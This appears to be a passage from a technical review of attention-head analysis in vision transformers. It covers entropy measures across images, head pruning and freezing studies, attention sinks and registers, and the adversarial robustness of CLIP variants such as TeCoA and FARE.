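### Comparing attention across images

To detect such movement, one can compare the same row across images. Take one head and one of its tokens, such as the CLS token, and let $a_m$ be that token's row for image $m$ out of $M$ images. Now pick an image at random and draw a position $J$ using the weights in its row. To someone who doesn't know which image it was, the probabilities of the positions are given by the average row $\bar a$, so the uncertainty is $H(\bar a)$. To someone who does know, the uncertainty is $H(a_m)$. The average difference is the mutual information between the attended position and the image:

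$$I(J;\text{image}) = H(\bar a) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(a_m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(a_m\,\|\,\bar a)$$

The last form follows from writing out the logarithms. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if its two distributions are identical, so the expression is zero exactly when every image produces the same row.

The table works this out for two images with four patches each.

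| Row for image 1 | Row for image 2 | Average entropy of the rows | Entropy of the average row | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.357 | 1.357 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.357 | 1.722 | 0.365 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

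The first two heads have the same entropy on each image, about 1.36 bits. The first head's attention is the same on both images, so its difference is 0. The second moves its main weight from the first patch to the second, which makes its average row (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and its difference about 0.37 bits. The other three heads show that both concentrated and even attention can stay the same across images, and that a fully concentrated head can depend on the image as much as two images allow.

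One should calculate the difference for each reading token, then average over tokens. Averaging each map's rows first could hide changes, such as two tokens swapping rows between images.

A head with a small difference can still matter. A head that attends to one patch in 99% of images and to another in the remaining 1% has a difference of only 0.08 bits but may be essential for that 1%. Small samples also make heads look more fixed than they are. With a single image the difference is always zero, and with $M$ images it can't exceed $\log_2 M$.

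The same subtraction can compare heads instead of images. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports the average entropy of individual heads and the entropy of their averaged attention. When a DINOv2 model was trained with two additional losses, its individual heads had lower entropy, but their averaged attention still covered much of the image. The heads had therefore focused on different parts of the image, but this doesn't show whether any head changes its attention from one image to the next.

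### What Entropy Attention Maps measures

Maisonnave, Haroun and Pégeot (2025), in *Exploiting Information Redundancy in Attention Maps for Extreme Quantization of Vision Transformers*, use entropy across images to make vision transformers cheaper to run. Their method is called Entropy Attention Maps (EAM). It takes the entropy of each single weight in the map, not of a row. For the weight with which token $i$ reads from token $j$, they recorded its value on 5% of the images in ImageNet and sorted the values into 256 equal bins between 0 and 1. If $p_{ij}(k)$ is the share of images whose value falls in bin $k$, the entropy is:

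$$H_{ij} = -\sum_{k=0}^{255}p_{ij}(k)\log_2 p_{ij}(k)$$

In the second row of the example above, the first two weights each take two values and have an entropy of 1 bit, while the last two never change and have an entropy of 0, so the average is 0.5 bits. For four heads of DeiT-Tiny, Maisonnave and colleagues report averages between 0.24 and 1.54 bits, out of a possible 8.

This measure detects fixed attention, but it depends on how often a weight changes bins, not how far it moves. Over two images, a change from 0.10 to 0.11 produces 1 bit, as does a change from 0.1 to 0.7. The bins are also coarse for small weights, since each is about 0.004 wide and the average weight among 197 tokens is about 0.005. Suppose a token gives half its attention to the CLS token and divides the rest equally among 140 of the 196 patches, with a different 140 for each image. Every patch weight stays in the lowest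 bin, so EAM would register no change, while the row comparison would give about 0.24 bits.

EAM then replaces a chosen share of the map's weights, those with the lowest entropy, with their averages over the images. It keeps every head and still computes the value vectors from the current image. The abstract describes low-entropy heads as contributing less information, but the main text cautions that low entropy doesn't make a head less important or mean it can be discarded.

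Maisonnave and colleagues tested the method on models whose weights and activations they had reduced to 4 bits of precision. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images each model classified correctly.

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits | 4 bits, 20% of attention weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 81.39 | 64.92 | 65.19 |
| ViT-Base | 84.54 | 68.46 | 68.16 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 72.21 | 57.91 | 58.02 |
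| DeiT-Small | 79.85 | 68.58 | 68.53 |
| DeiT-Base | 81.80 | 75.31 | 75.64 |
| Swin-Tiny | 81.30 | 70.67 | 70.55 |
| Swin-Small | 83.23 | 79.45 | 79.63 |

Freezing a fifth of the weights changed accuracy by at most a third of a point. But the reduction to 4 bits had already lowered accuracy by 4 to 16 points, so the test doesn't show how much freezing would affect a full-precision model. Freezing half the weights lowered accuracy by less than 2 points in the Swin models and by about 10 points in DeiT-Small.

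Freezing randomly chosen weights did much more damage. On DeiT-Tiny, EAM beat random freezing by 12 to 56 points, depending on the share frozen. On Swin-Small the gap was only 1 to 7 points, perhaps because Swin restricts attention to small windows, which would limit how far an error can spread. Entropy is better than chance at finding weights the model can keep constant. Many of these may always be close to zero, though, and a comparison with freezing the smallest weights would show whether entropy improves on that simpler rule.

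### A head with a fixed map can still be useful

Some heads in vision transformers seem to attend by position. Joseph used Prisma, a software library for studying vision transformers, and found geometric attention patterns in the first layer of a ViT with 49 patches. Joseph names a "corner head", an "edges head" and a "modulus head". The last name presumably refers to a pattern that repeats at regular intervals in the sequence of patches. The model can learn such patterns because each token includes a position embedding.

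Joseph identified these heads by looking at their attention maps, without measuring entropy or ablating the heads. If the maps are as fixed as they look, the row comparison would give a value near zero, even though the heads' outputs would still depend on the image.

The way to test whether a head needs a changing map is to fix the map and leave the rest of the head alone. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, did this with three families of language models: BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They replaced each head's map with its average over a set of texts:

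$$C_h = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}A_h^{(m)}$$

If a head's map never changes, the replacement has no effect. If it does, the drop in score shows how much the model relies on those changes. They froze each model and trained a small classifier on the token states from all its layers. With every map fixed, scores fell by 8% on average and never by more than 20%. With half the maps fixed, scores showed no major drop in almost all cases, and some rose slightly.

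For the base version of RoBERTa, they also tried replacing every map with zeros, which is equivalent to removing all the heads.

| Task | Original maps | Average maps | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammaticality (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Judging sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judging whether one text follows from another (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
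| Finding names (NER) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Labelling parts of speech (POS) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

On finding names, fixing the attention maps lowered the score by 0.03, while removing the heads lowered it by 0.35. Most of the heads' contribution to this task therefore came from moving information between tokens along fixed routes. A search for fixed maps would have flagged many of these heads, and deleting them would have severely hurt the model's performance. The small losses on paraphrases are weaker evidence, because some of the altered models did little better than always giving the most common answer.

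About 90% of the average maps had a diagonal pattern, with tokens attending mostly to themselves or their neighbours. Maps averaged over the MNLI texts worked about as well on the other tasks as maps averaged over each task's own texts. Models that initially performed better lost more performance when Hassid and colleagues fixed their maps, which suggests that stronger models rely more on attention that varies with the input. All three families also lost more when predicting hidden words, their original training task.

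To choose which half of the maps to fix, Hassid and colleagues didn't use entropy. They mixed each head's current map with its average and let training set the proportions:

$$B_h = \lambda_h A_h + (1-\lambda_h)C_h$$

A low $\lambda_h$ means the classifier did well with the fixed map. On the one task with a reported comparison, choosing heads by $\lambda_h$ worked better than choosing them at random or by layer. The advantage of $\lambda_h$ over entropy is that it measures whether changes in the map help with a task, not just whether they occur.

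Nobody appears to have run the full experiment on an image classifier, although it would be easier there because every image has the same number of patches in the same places. In the closest vision test, Yang and colleagues used fixed attention maps in a video model and recovered part of the loss from ablating its local heads.

### Do concentrated heads matter more or less?

Methods for removing heads more often use the entropy of rows within one input, and they disagree about what a low value means. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, treat it as a reason to keep a head. Their score, HIES, combines low entropy with the gradient-based importance score of Michel and colleagues:

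$$\mathrm{HIES}_h = \alpha\,\hat I_h + (1-\alpha)(1-\hat E_h)$$

Here $\hat I_h$ is the head's importance and $\hat E_h$ its attention entropy, both rescaled to range from 0 to 1 across the heads. The method removes the heads with the lowest scores. Choi and colleagues added entropy because two heads can have similar gradient scores even when one attends to a few decisive words and the other to everything. In one sentence that a pruned BERT misclassified, some of the removed heads had been attending to the words that revealed the sentiment.

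The table gives BERT's average score on eight language tasks. The original model scores 86.8.

| Heads removed | Random | Lowest entropy first | Lowest gradient importance first | Lowest HIES first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.7 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| 30% | 79.6 | 73.6 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| 50% | 69.8 | 66.4 | 79.5 | 81.4 |

Removing the most concentrated heads first was worse than removing heads at random once 30% were gone, so in BERT these heads are more useful than average. But most of HIES's advantage over random removal comes from the gradient score. With 50% of heads removed, gradient importance alone is 9.7 points better than random removal, and including entropy adds another 1.9. Choi and colleagues also tuned $\alpha$ for each task and each share of heads removed. Since a value close to 1 nearly reproduces the gradient score, this tuning gives HIES a built-in advantage over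 the gradient score alone.

They also support the score with theory. They derive an upper limit on how much worse a pruned model does on new data than on its training data. This limit rises less when the removed heads have high entropy, but it doesn't predict the actual loss. They also conclude that the gradients of the two scores point in unrelated directions on average, but this assumes that the quantities behind them are uncorrelated, which they checked only in BERT and Llama-2-7B.

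On image classification with ViT-Large, removing 20% of the heads using HIES left accuracy 49.8% higher, in relative terms, than removing the same share using gradient importance. Accuracy with gradient importance had already collapsed, so the large gain partly reflects how badly the baseline did. The comparison didn't include entropy alone.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made the opposite assumption and tested low entropy as a sign that a head is inactive. For every language model they tested, another score let them safely zero more heads. They chose not to test high entropy because heads in early layers often spread their attention widely, and early layers tend to be important.

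The two studies are compatible if some low-entropy heads concentrate on a token that matters and others on a token that contributes almost nothing.

### Attention sinks and registers

The tokens that contribute almost nothing are often attention sinks. In language models, the sink is usually the first token, but it can also be a punctuation mark or a word such as "and". One text can contain several sinks.

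Row entropy can't distinguish a useful head from one that attends mainly to a sink. A head that puts 95% of its attention on one token and spreads the rest evenly over 196 others has an entropy of about 0.67 bits, whether that token is a sink or the eye of the animal to be classified. If it is a sink, most of the head's output can still come from the other 5% of its attention. For example, if the sink's value vector has length 0.01 and all the others have length 1, the sink contributes at most 0.0095 to the size of the output, while the other tokens can contribute up to 0.05.

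Comparing rows across images creates a different problem in vision transformers. The sink may be an uninformative patch, like the outliers that Golovanevsky and colleagues found, and its position can vary from image to image. A head that always attends to the sink will therefore seem to respond to the image. In the worked example, the 0.7 weight could have moved to the second patch just because the sink had moved there. The difference would still be 0.37 bits, even if both patches had near-zero value vectors and the output never changed.

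Registers, which are blank tokens added to the input alongside the patches, can cause the opposite error. Joseph credits them to Darcet and colleagues in 2023 and notes that they greatly improved the attention maps of vision transformers. A register has the same place in the sequence for every image, so a head that always reads from it has a fixed row and a difference of zero. But if the register has collected information about the whole image, the head passes on something different for each image. Ordinary patches may have the same effect in models without registers, since Joseph notes that patches in the upper layers of CLIP also store information about the whole image.

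Excluding sinks and registers and rescaling the remaining weights would show how a head divides the rest of its attention. This would also discard any information the head takes from those tokens, so it makes sense to calculate the entropy both with and without them. Another option is to multiply each weight by the length of its value vector, which reduces the influence of sinks but keeps informative registers. A more direct solution is to measure the head's output.

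### The entropy of a head's output

Activation entropy applies the across-image idea to a head's output. Let $Z$ be the output after sorting it into a limited number of categories, and let $p(z)$ be the share of images that fall in category $z$:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

A trained classifier normally always gives the same output for the same image. $Z$ therefore has no randomness of its own, and $H(Z)$ equals the information $Z$ carries about which image the model received. If $H(Z)$ is zero, the head is sample-independent, at least as far as the categories can distinguish.

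A high value doesn't make the head useful, because its output may vary for reasons unrelated to the task. One can test this by calculating the entropy again among images with the same label $Y$ and subtracting the average:

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid Y)$$

This is the information the output carries about the label. The next table again uses the invented classifier that separates cats from other animals, with cats in half the pictures.

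| What the head writes | $H(Z)$ | $H(Z\mid Y)$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for a cat's ears, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 or 0, matching the label in 90% of pictures of each kind | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 outdoors and 0 indoors, each equally common for cats and other animals | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outdoor head varies as much as the ear head but is noisy for this task.

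Even a difference of zero doesn't prove that a head is useless. Suppose another head outputs 1 for cats indoors and for other animals outdoors, and 0 otherwise. Neither this head nor the outdoor head provides any information about the label on its own, but together they identify every cat. Testing heads one at a time would classify both as noisy. It can also overrate duplicates, since two identical ear heads would each score a full bit even though the classifier may need only one of the heads.

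The result also depends on the dataset. Suppose 95% of water birds appear on water and 95% of land birds on land. A head that detects only water then carries 0.71 bits about the type of bird, but it carries none in a dataset where background and bird type are unrelated. Such a head resembles the interfering heads that Lu and colleagues removed from OpenCLIP.

Entropy also doesn't show how strongly a head affects the model. If the categories are relative to each head's own range, a head whose output values are a thousand times smaller gets the same entropy, even though it may have little effect on later layers. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' most successful score in language models measured the size of the head's output.

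### Bins, dimensions and sample size

Before the output matrix is applied, a real head in ViT-Base produces 64 numbers for each of 197 tokens, rather than a single 0 or 1. Sorting these numbers into categories creates serious problems.

Every head has zero entropy if there is only one category, and maximum entropy if the categories are so narrow that each image gets its own. For a single continuous number, halving the bin width adds about one bit, so two heads are comparable only if they use the same bins. Choosing bins that each contain the same number of images gives every head whose output varies the same $H(Z)$, so $H(Z)$ can't distinguish those heads, though the comparison with labels still works.

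The number of dimensions matters more. Dividing each of the 64 numbers for a single token into only "high" and "low" gives $2^{64}$ categories, or about 18 billion billion, while ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images. If a head writes pure noise and each image lands in its own category, the estimate of $H(Z)$ is $\log_2 50{,}000$, or 15.6 bits. Each of the 1,000 classes has 50 images, so the estimate of $H(Z\mid Y)$ is $\log_2 50$, or 5.6 bits. The difference is 10 bits, the most that any head could carry about 1,000 classes, so pure noise would appear to identify the class perfectly.

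Shuffling the labels exposes the error. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so any information the head seems to carry about them comes from the method. Here the shuffled labels would also give 10 bits, and subtracting that from the original 10 bits leaves zero.

A milder form of this problem remains even with a single number per head. If $K$ is the number of bins, $C$ the number of classes and $N$ the number of images, a head unrelated to the labels will on average appear to carry about

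$$\frac{(K-1)(C-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

provided each bin contains enough images from each class. With 16 bins, 1,000 classes and 50,000 images, this is roughly 0.2 bits. With two classes it is only 0.0002. Small differences between heads therefore mean little on ImageNet unless one corrects for this effect.

Estimates are more reliable if a head's output is first reduced to a few numbers, but this loses information. Basile and colleagues found that the outputs of late heads vary along many directions, so a one-number summary would leave out most of what those heads write.

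Murphy's method penalizes heads for communicating. It doesn't require binning, because the penalty on each code also sets an upper limit on how much information the code carries. This makes it possible to measure each head patch by patch. With the weakest penalty, most patches received messages that depended on the input. Training should eliminate noisy heads, because their messages would raise the penalty without improving the classification. But the method requires training a new model, so it can't measure the heads of an existing one.

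### A shortcut for whole layers

Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner*, avoided bins by assuming that each number in a layer's output follows a bell curve. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its standard deviation $\sigma$, so, leaving out constants, they could score a layer by adding up logarithms:

$$H_\sigma = \sum_{j}\log\sigma_j$$

The sum runs over the channels, which are the numbers in each token's vector. The score is quick to calculate, but it treats the channels as independent and so counts repeated information more than once. It also depends on scale, since doubling a layer's output adds $\log 2$ for every channel without adding any information. A low score may therefore mean that a layer's outputs are small, not that they are nearly the same for every image.

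In DeiT-B, the attention layers near the input had lower entropy than those near the output. Lin and colleagues selected layers for removal one at a time, rather than taking those with the lowest entropy, because the effect of removing one layer depends on which others are missing. At each step, they kept the selected layers switched off, switched off each remaining attention layer in turn, and selected the one that changed the entropy of the final output least. The layer nearest the input had the lowest entropy, but the procedure chose the fourth layer first.

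After selecting the layers, they faded them out over 300 epochs of training.

| Attention layers removed, out of 12 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| 5, chosen by effect on output entropy | 81.8% |
| 6, chosen by effect on output entropy | 81.5% |
| 4, chosen at random | 79.9% |

Removing six random layers lowered accuracy by about 7 points, so the choice of layers mattered, although they tried only three random selections for each number of layers. Four of the five layers they removed without loss were among the first five. This seems to conflict with Yun and Ro's finding that early layers suffered most from losing heads, but Yun and Ro didn't retrain their model. After training, the MLPs that followed the removed layers had higher entropy than before, which is consistent with those MLPs taking over some of the attention layers' work. The experiment shows that a retrained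 network can compensate for losing these attention layers, but it doesn't show that they were idle in the original network.

### Has anyone checked activation entropy against ablation?

No published study seems to have scored the individual heads of an ordinary vision transformer by activation entropy and then ablated them to test the scores. In the closest work, Maisonnave and colleagues froze attention weights, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed heads in language models using other scores. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy fell as their measure of a layer's effect rose, but they removed between one and five layers at a time. Removing more layers would tend to increase both the measured effect and the damage, so the relationship partly reflects how many layers they removed. Their measure also requires switching layers off, so it can't replace ablation.

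Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average, so it has no effect on a head whose output never changes. Finding that the model tolerates mean ablation of heads with almost no entropy would therefore be weak evidence that the entropy score is useful.

Heads whose outputs vary are the informative cases. Researchers could estimate each head's information about the label on one set of images, subtract the estimate for shuffled labels, and mean-ablate the heads on another set. The score would be worth using only if it predicted the loss of accuracy better than the size of the head's output does. They would also need to ablate heads in pairs or larger groups, since a score for single heads can't detect duplicates or heads that are informative only in combination.

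## Do the heads of robust and ordinary vision transformers differ?

The heads of robust and ordinary vision transformers can differ sharply in the first layer. In two versions of CLIP trained to resist adversarial attacks, the first attention layer produces almost the same output for every image, while in ordinary CLIP its output varies widely. In a smaller image classifier, the same kind of training seems to make the heads of the last layer less alike. Neither result shows how many heads could be removed from a robust model. Fine-tuning on blurred or noisy images produces much smaller changes.

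### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average loss on the training images. In adversarial training, experimenters first alter each image to raise the loss as much as possible, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\right]$$

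Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\delta$ for the alteration. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to each colour value separately. A common choice is 4/255, which allows each value to change by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Researchers approximate the worst alteration with projected gradient descent (PGD). They calculate which way each colour value should move to raise the loss, move each value a small step in that direction, bring any change that exceeds the limit back within it, and repeat. They compute new alterations throughout training, because an alteration that causes errors with the current weights may not do so after the weights are updated.

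Adversarial fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model. It produced TeCoA and FARE, two versions of CLIP's image encoder. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared both with ordinary CLIP on 16 image datasets. Ordinary CLIP classified 69.8% of unaltered images correctly on average, but its accuracy fell to zero under an attack with a limit of 4/255. TeCoA scored 49.6% without the attack and 48.2% with it, and FARE scored 56.2% and 52.8%.

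Some authors use "adversarial" more loosely. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a model on blurred or noisy images. A corruption $c$, chosen without reference to the model, takes the place of the search for the worst alteration:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}\bigl(f_\theta(c(x)),\,y\bigr)\right]$$

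This trains corruption robustness, and a model can have one kind of robustness without another. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested six TeCoA and FARE models on unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers often misclassify, and on photographs of objects with misleading words attached. The robust models scored 34.2% on the first set and 31.6% on the second, both lower than ordinary CLIP.

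### A first layer that hardly responds to the image

To find out where the robustness of TeCoA and FARE comes from, Nie and colleagues started with ordinary CLIP and replaced its parts with FARE's one at a time, starting from the input end. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 55.0% when they replaced only the embedding layer, which turns patches into tokens. It rose to 80.7% when they also replaced the first attention layer. Further replacements added little, and TeCoA's parts gave similar results. On a set of flower photographs, replacing the deeper layers lowered accuracy both with and without an attack. Because the replacements always started from the input end, the experiment doesn't show how much the later layers could contribute on their own.

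FARE's embedding layer strengthens broad shapes and weakens fine detail, which removes some of the attack before attention begins. Removing it early could matter a lot, because an attack's effects grow as they pass through the network. In the vision transformer studied in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025), 80–100% of the embeddings in the first three layers kept a similarity of at least 0.8 to their unattacked versions, while many in the last three layers diverged much further.

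Nie and colleagues then measured how much the output of the first attention layer depends on the image. They compared its output for pairs of natural images, and for a natural image and a blank white one.

| Cosine similarity of first-layer attention outputs | CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different natural images | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.985 |
| A natural image and a white image | 0.374 | 0.898 | 0.948 |

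These figures describe the output of the whole attention layer, with all its heads combined, rather than attention maps or individual heads. One can read them by splitting the output into its average $\mu$ over all images and a part that varies from image to image, with mean squared length $\sigma^2$. If the varying parts of different images are unrelated and the outputs have similar lengths, the expected similarity of two images is roughly:

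$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sigma^2}$$

On this reading, the part of the output that varies across samples makes up about 63% of its squared length in CLIP but only 1.5% in FARE. The layer's output is therefore nearly the same for every sample in FARE, though two heads could still vary in ways that cancel when the layer adds them.

However, the similarity would also rise from 0.37 to 0.985 if CLIP's constant part became about eleven times as long and the varying part stayed the same. The layer would still write the same information about the image, but the next normalisation step would shrink that information relative to the constant, so later layers might be affected in much the same way. Nie and colleagues don't report comparing the lengths.

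The image still reaches the later layers even if the attention output is constant, because the residual stream carries the patch tokens past the attention step. Those layers also seem to do what the first block does in ordinary CLIP. When Nie and colleagues compared layers between models, the first block of ordinary CLIP was more similar to the third to sixth blocks of the robust versions than to their first. Nie and colleagues suggest that the robust models extract edges and textures later.

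The attention maps help explain how the output can stay so constant. In ordinary CLIP, the CLS token in the first layer attends to the outlines and textures of objects. In FARE, it attends mostly to white or blank areas, often in the background. The location of these areas varies between images, so the map can change considerably, but the head's output changes little because white patches contain much the same thing. Measuring the entropy of the maps across images could therefore miss the constancy in FARE, as it could with attention sinks that change position, but measuring the entropy of the outputs should detect it.

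### Which first-layer heads help under attack

Nie and colleagues also scored each first-layer head in FARE by its Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Let $v(S)$ be the model's performance under attack when only the heads in set $S$ are active, and let $H$ be the number of heads in the layer. The score of head $h$ is then:

$$\phi_h = \sum_{S\not\ni h}\frac{|S|!\,(H-|S|-1)!}{H!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{h\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

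The Shapley value of head $h$ is the average improvement from adding it when heads are added in random order. Unlike removing one head at a time, this method gives duplicates some credit. In the earlier cat example, the two ear detectors would each have a Shapley value of 25 points, although either can be removed alone without loss.

On attacked images from Caltech256, most of FARE's first-layer heads had positive scores, and those with the highest scores attended heavily to pure white regions. A small minority of heads slightly reduced robustness. Their attention was more diffuse and followed objects, much like attention in ordinary CLIP.

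Nie and colleagues call this causal evidence that suppressing textures in favour of stable regions is one of the main sources of early robustness. The scores measure the effect of including a head, but they inferred the link to white regions from the attention maps of the highest- and lowest-scoring heads, without changing where those heads attend. A head that helps the model classify any image, attacked or not, would also score well. Scoring the same heads on unaltered images would separate general usefulness from robustness.

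The scores also depend on what replaces a removed head. The later layers learned to work with the constant that these heads supply, so setting a head to zero could do damage just by removing that constant, as with head C in the cat example.

The reason white regions should be stable is also uncertain. Nie and colleagues argue that a small change has little relative effect on a pixel that is already near the maximum of 255. But the embedding layer is linear, so a change of 4 shifts the embedding of a bright patch as much as that of a dark one. White pixels can't become brighter, so an attacker can move them in only one direction. This is a definite advantage, but black pixels share it because they can't become darker.

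### Replacing the first layer's output with a constant

A further experiment changes the layer directly. Nie and colleagues left ordinary CLIP's weights as they were, blurred away the finest detail of each image with a filter and replaced the output $h$ of the first attention layer with a mixture:

$$\hat h = \alpha A + \beta h$$

Here $A$, which they call an anchor, is a fixed matrix, the same for every image. They tested the filter and the anchor separately and together. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under attack.

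| Change to ordinary CLIP | Caltech256 (objects) | SUN397 (scenes) | EuroSAT (satellite images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 / 0.0 | 66.8 / 0.0 | 54.8 / 0.0 |
| Anchor only | 88.3 / 44.2 | 67.2 / 17.6 | 42.2 / 1.8 |
| Filter only | 87.3 / 57.5 | 64.9 / 27.9 | 52.0 / 16.8 |
| Both | 86.9 / 82.5 | 65.9 / 58.2 | 46.2 / 36.7 |

The anchor helped on its own, but much more when combined with the filter. On unaltered images, it barely lowered accuracy for objects and scenes but lowered it by over 12 points for satellite images.

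The three versions of the anchor don't support the same explanation. One uses FARE's response to a white image with $\beta = 0$, which discards all of the first-layer heads' output for the current image. Together with the filter, this version lowered CLIP's average accuracy on the 16 datasets from 69.8% to 64.5% and raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.6%. Ordinary CLIP therefore doesn't need most of this output, at least for classification, and an attacker may be able to exploit the unneeded part.

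Another version learns the anchor from 2,000 attacked images and keeps a fifth of the layer's own output. This resembles Li and Janson's search for the least harmful constant, except that it minimises the loss under attack. Its accuracy was 67.0% without an attack and 57.2% with one.

The third version requires no training and takes the anchor from ordinary CLIP's response to a white image. It sets $\beta$ to −0.8, so the layer still responds to the image at 80% of its original strength, but with the sign reversed. It reached 48.4% under attack. This result can't be explained by the layer ignoring the image, because its output still varies with the image. The reversed signal might cancel part of the attack elsewhere in the residual stream, but the experiment doesn't test that.

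The accuracies under attack may also be too high. The training-free version scored 48.4% against one component of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but only 39.2% against PGD with the same limit. The version with a learned anchor beat FARE by 4.4 points against the AutoAttack component but was level with it against PGD, at 53.5% to 53.7%. FARE loses surprisingly little under attack. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022), an adversarially trained DeiT-S classifier fell from 66.4% to 35.6% accuracy when attacked with the same limit. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast is large enough to justify testing TeCoA, FARE and the anchors with stronger attacks.

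With that reservation, the experiments on TeCoA and FARE suggest that early-layer heads whose output is nearly the same for every input may help a model resist attack. Such heads look like candidates for removal in an ordinary model, but in FARE they may be protecting the rest of the network.

### Fine-tuning on blur and noise

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of an ordinary ViT-Base classifier on 10,000 ImageNet images with one of three strengths of blur or noise, then tested each copy on 1,000 new images.

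| Model | Accuracy on strongly blurred images | Correct class among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.649 | 0.860 |
| Tuned on blur level 1 | 0.725 | 0.905 |
| Tuned on blur level 2 | 0.744 | 0.922 |
| Tuned on blur level 4 | 0.753 | 0.929 |

The 10-point gain in accuracy is well beyond chance, though the gap between the last two models is smaller than the sampling error of about 1.4 points. Training on noise likewise improved accuracy on noisy images. But training on either blur or noise made little or no difference to accuracy on images with the other kind of damage. Accuracy on undamaged images also barely changed, so the gain came from adapting to one kind of damage rather than from extra training in general.

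To see where in the network the improvement arises, they applied the final classifier to the CLS token after each layer. The models tuned on the strongest corruption began to outperform the original model in the middle to late layers and reached the correct class earlier, especially on blurred images. In FARE, however, most of the robustness arises before the second block. Both results can be correct, since the attacks, training and methods all differ.

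The evidence about attention is harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues averaged the entropy of each attention row over all tokens and heads in a layer, then compared the averages for each original image and its corrupted copy. Fine-tuning on blur changed the size of this difference. With noise, the original and tuned models differed mainly in layers 2 to 5. The direction of the change is unclear because Gao and colleagues interpret a negative difference as a sign of more concentrated attention on corrupted images, but elsewhere interpret a high difference the same way.

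Even with the direction settled, an average over heads couldn't show which heads had changed. If a layer has two heads with entropies of 2 and 4 bits, the average stays at 3 whether fine-tuning changes both to 3 bits or swaps their values. Because the entropy is measured within single images, it also can't show whether a head ignores the image.

Finally, Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the second-to-last layer. A sparse autoencoder describes each output as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Within each model, they measured how similar the active features were for an image and its blurred copy. The distribution of similarities was nearly identical in the original and fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning doesn't seem to have made the model represent a blurred image more like a sharp one. The two models may still have different features, because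 the study didn't compare features between models.

### Is widely spread attention harder to attack?

In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) argue that attention is harder to attack when each token attends to many others. They measure this by the attention degree, the average number of tokens each token attends to. They study anomaly detection, which means finding defects in manufactured objects or signs of disease in medical scans.

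They sorted brain scans into five groups by the attention degree of a ViT's last layer, then attacked the model. The model lost less accuracy in locating anomalies in the groups with higher degrees. This held for both an ordinary and an adversarially trained model, and the adversarially trained one had higher degrees overall. This is a correlation across images, and scans with a high attention degree may also have larger or clearer anomalies, which would be harder to disguise.

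Nafez and colleagues support the pattern with a mathematical argument. Suppose an attacker wants to change the layer's output by $R$. If one ignores changes in the attention map $A$ itself, the attacker needs a change $\Delta X$ in the input tokens that satisfies:

$$A\,\Delta X\,W_V = R$$

If every token attends only to itself, $A$ has no effect on the change. If attention is spread out, $A$ averages the tokens, so the attacker may need a large input change to produce a given difference after averaging. The conclusion of the full argument, which also covers changes in $A$, is that sparse attention usually makes an attack easier.

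But the argument gives only an upper limit on the change an attacker needs. Guaranteeing protection would require proof that no smaller change is enough.

| Change to the two tokens' values | Change in outputs if each attends to itself | Change in outputs if attention is even |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | +1 and +1 | +1 and +1 |
| +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
| +1 and 0 | +1 and 0 | +0.5 and +0.5 |

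Attention spread evenly over two tokens cancels opposing changes and dilutes a change to one of them, but it does not protect against a change that moves both the same way. An attacker who can alter the whole image can try to coordinate changes across patches. Spread-out attention should therefore help more against random noise or an attack on a single patch than against a coordinated attack.

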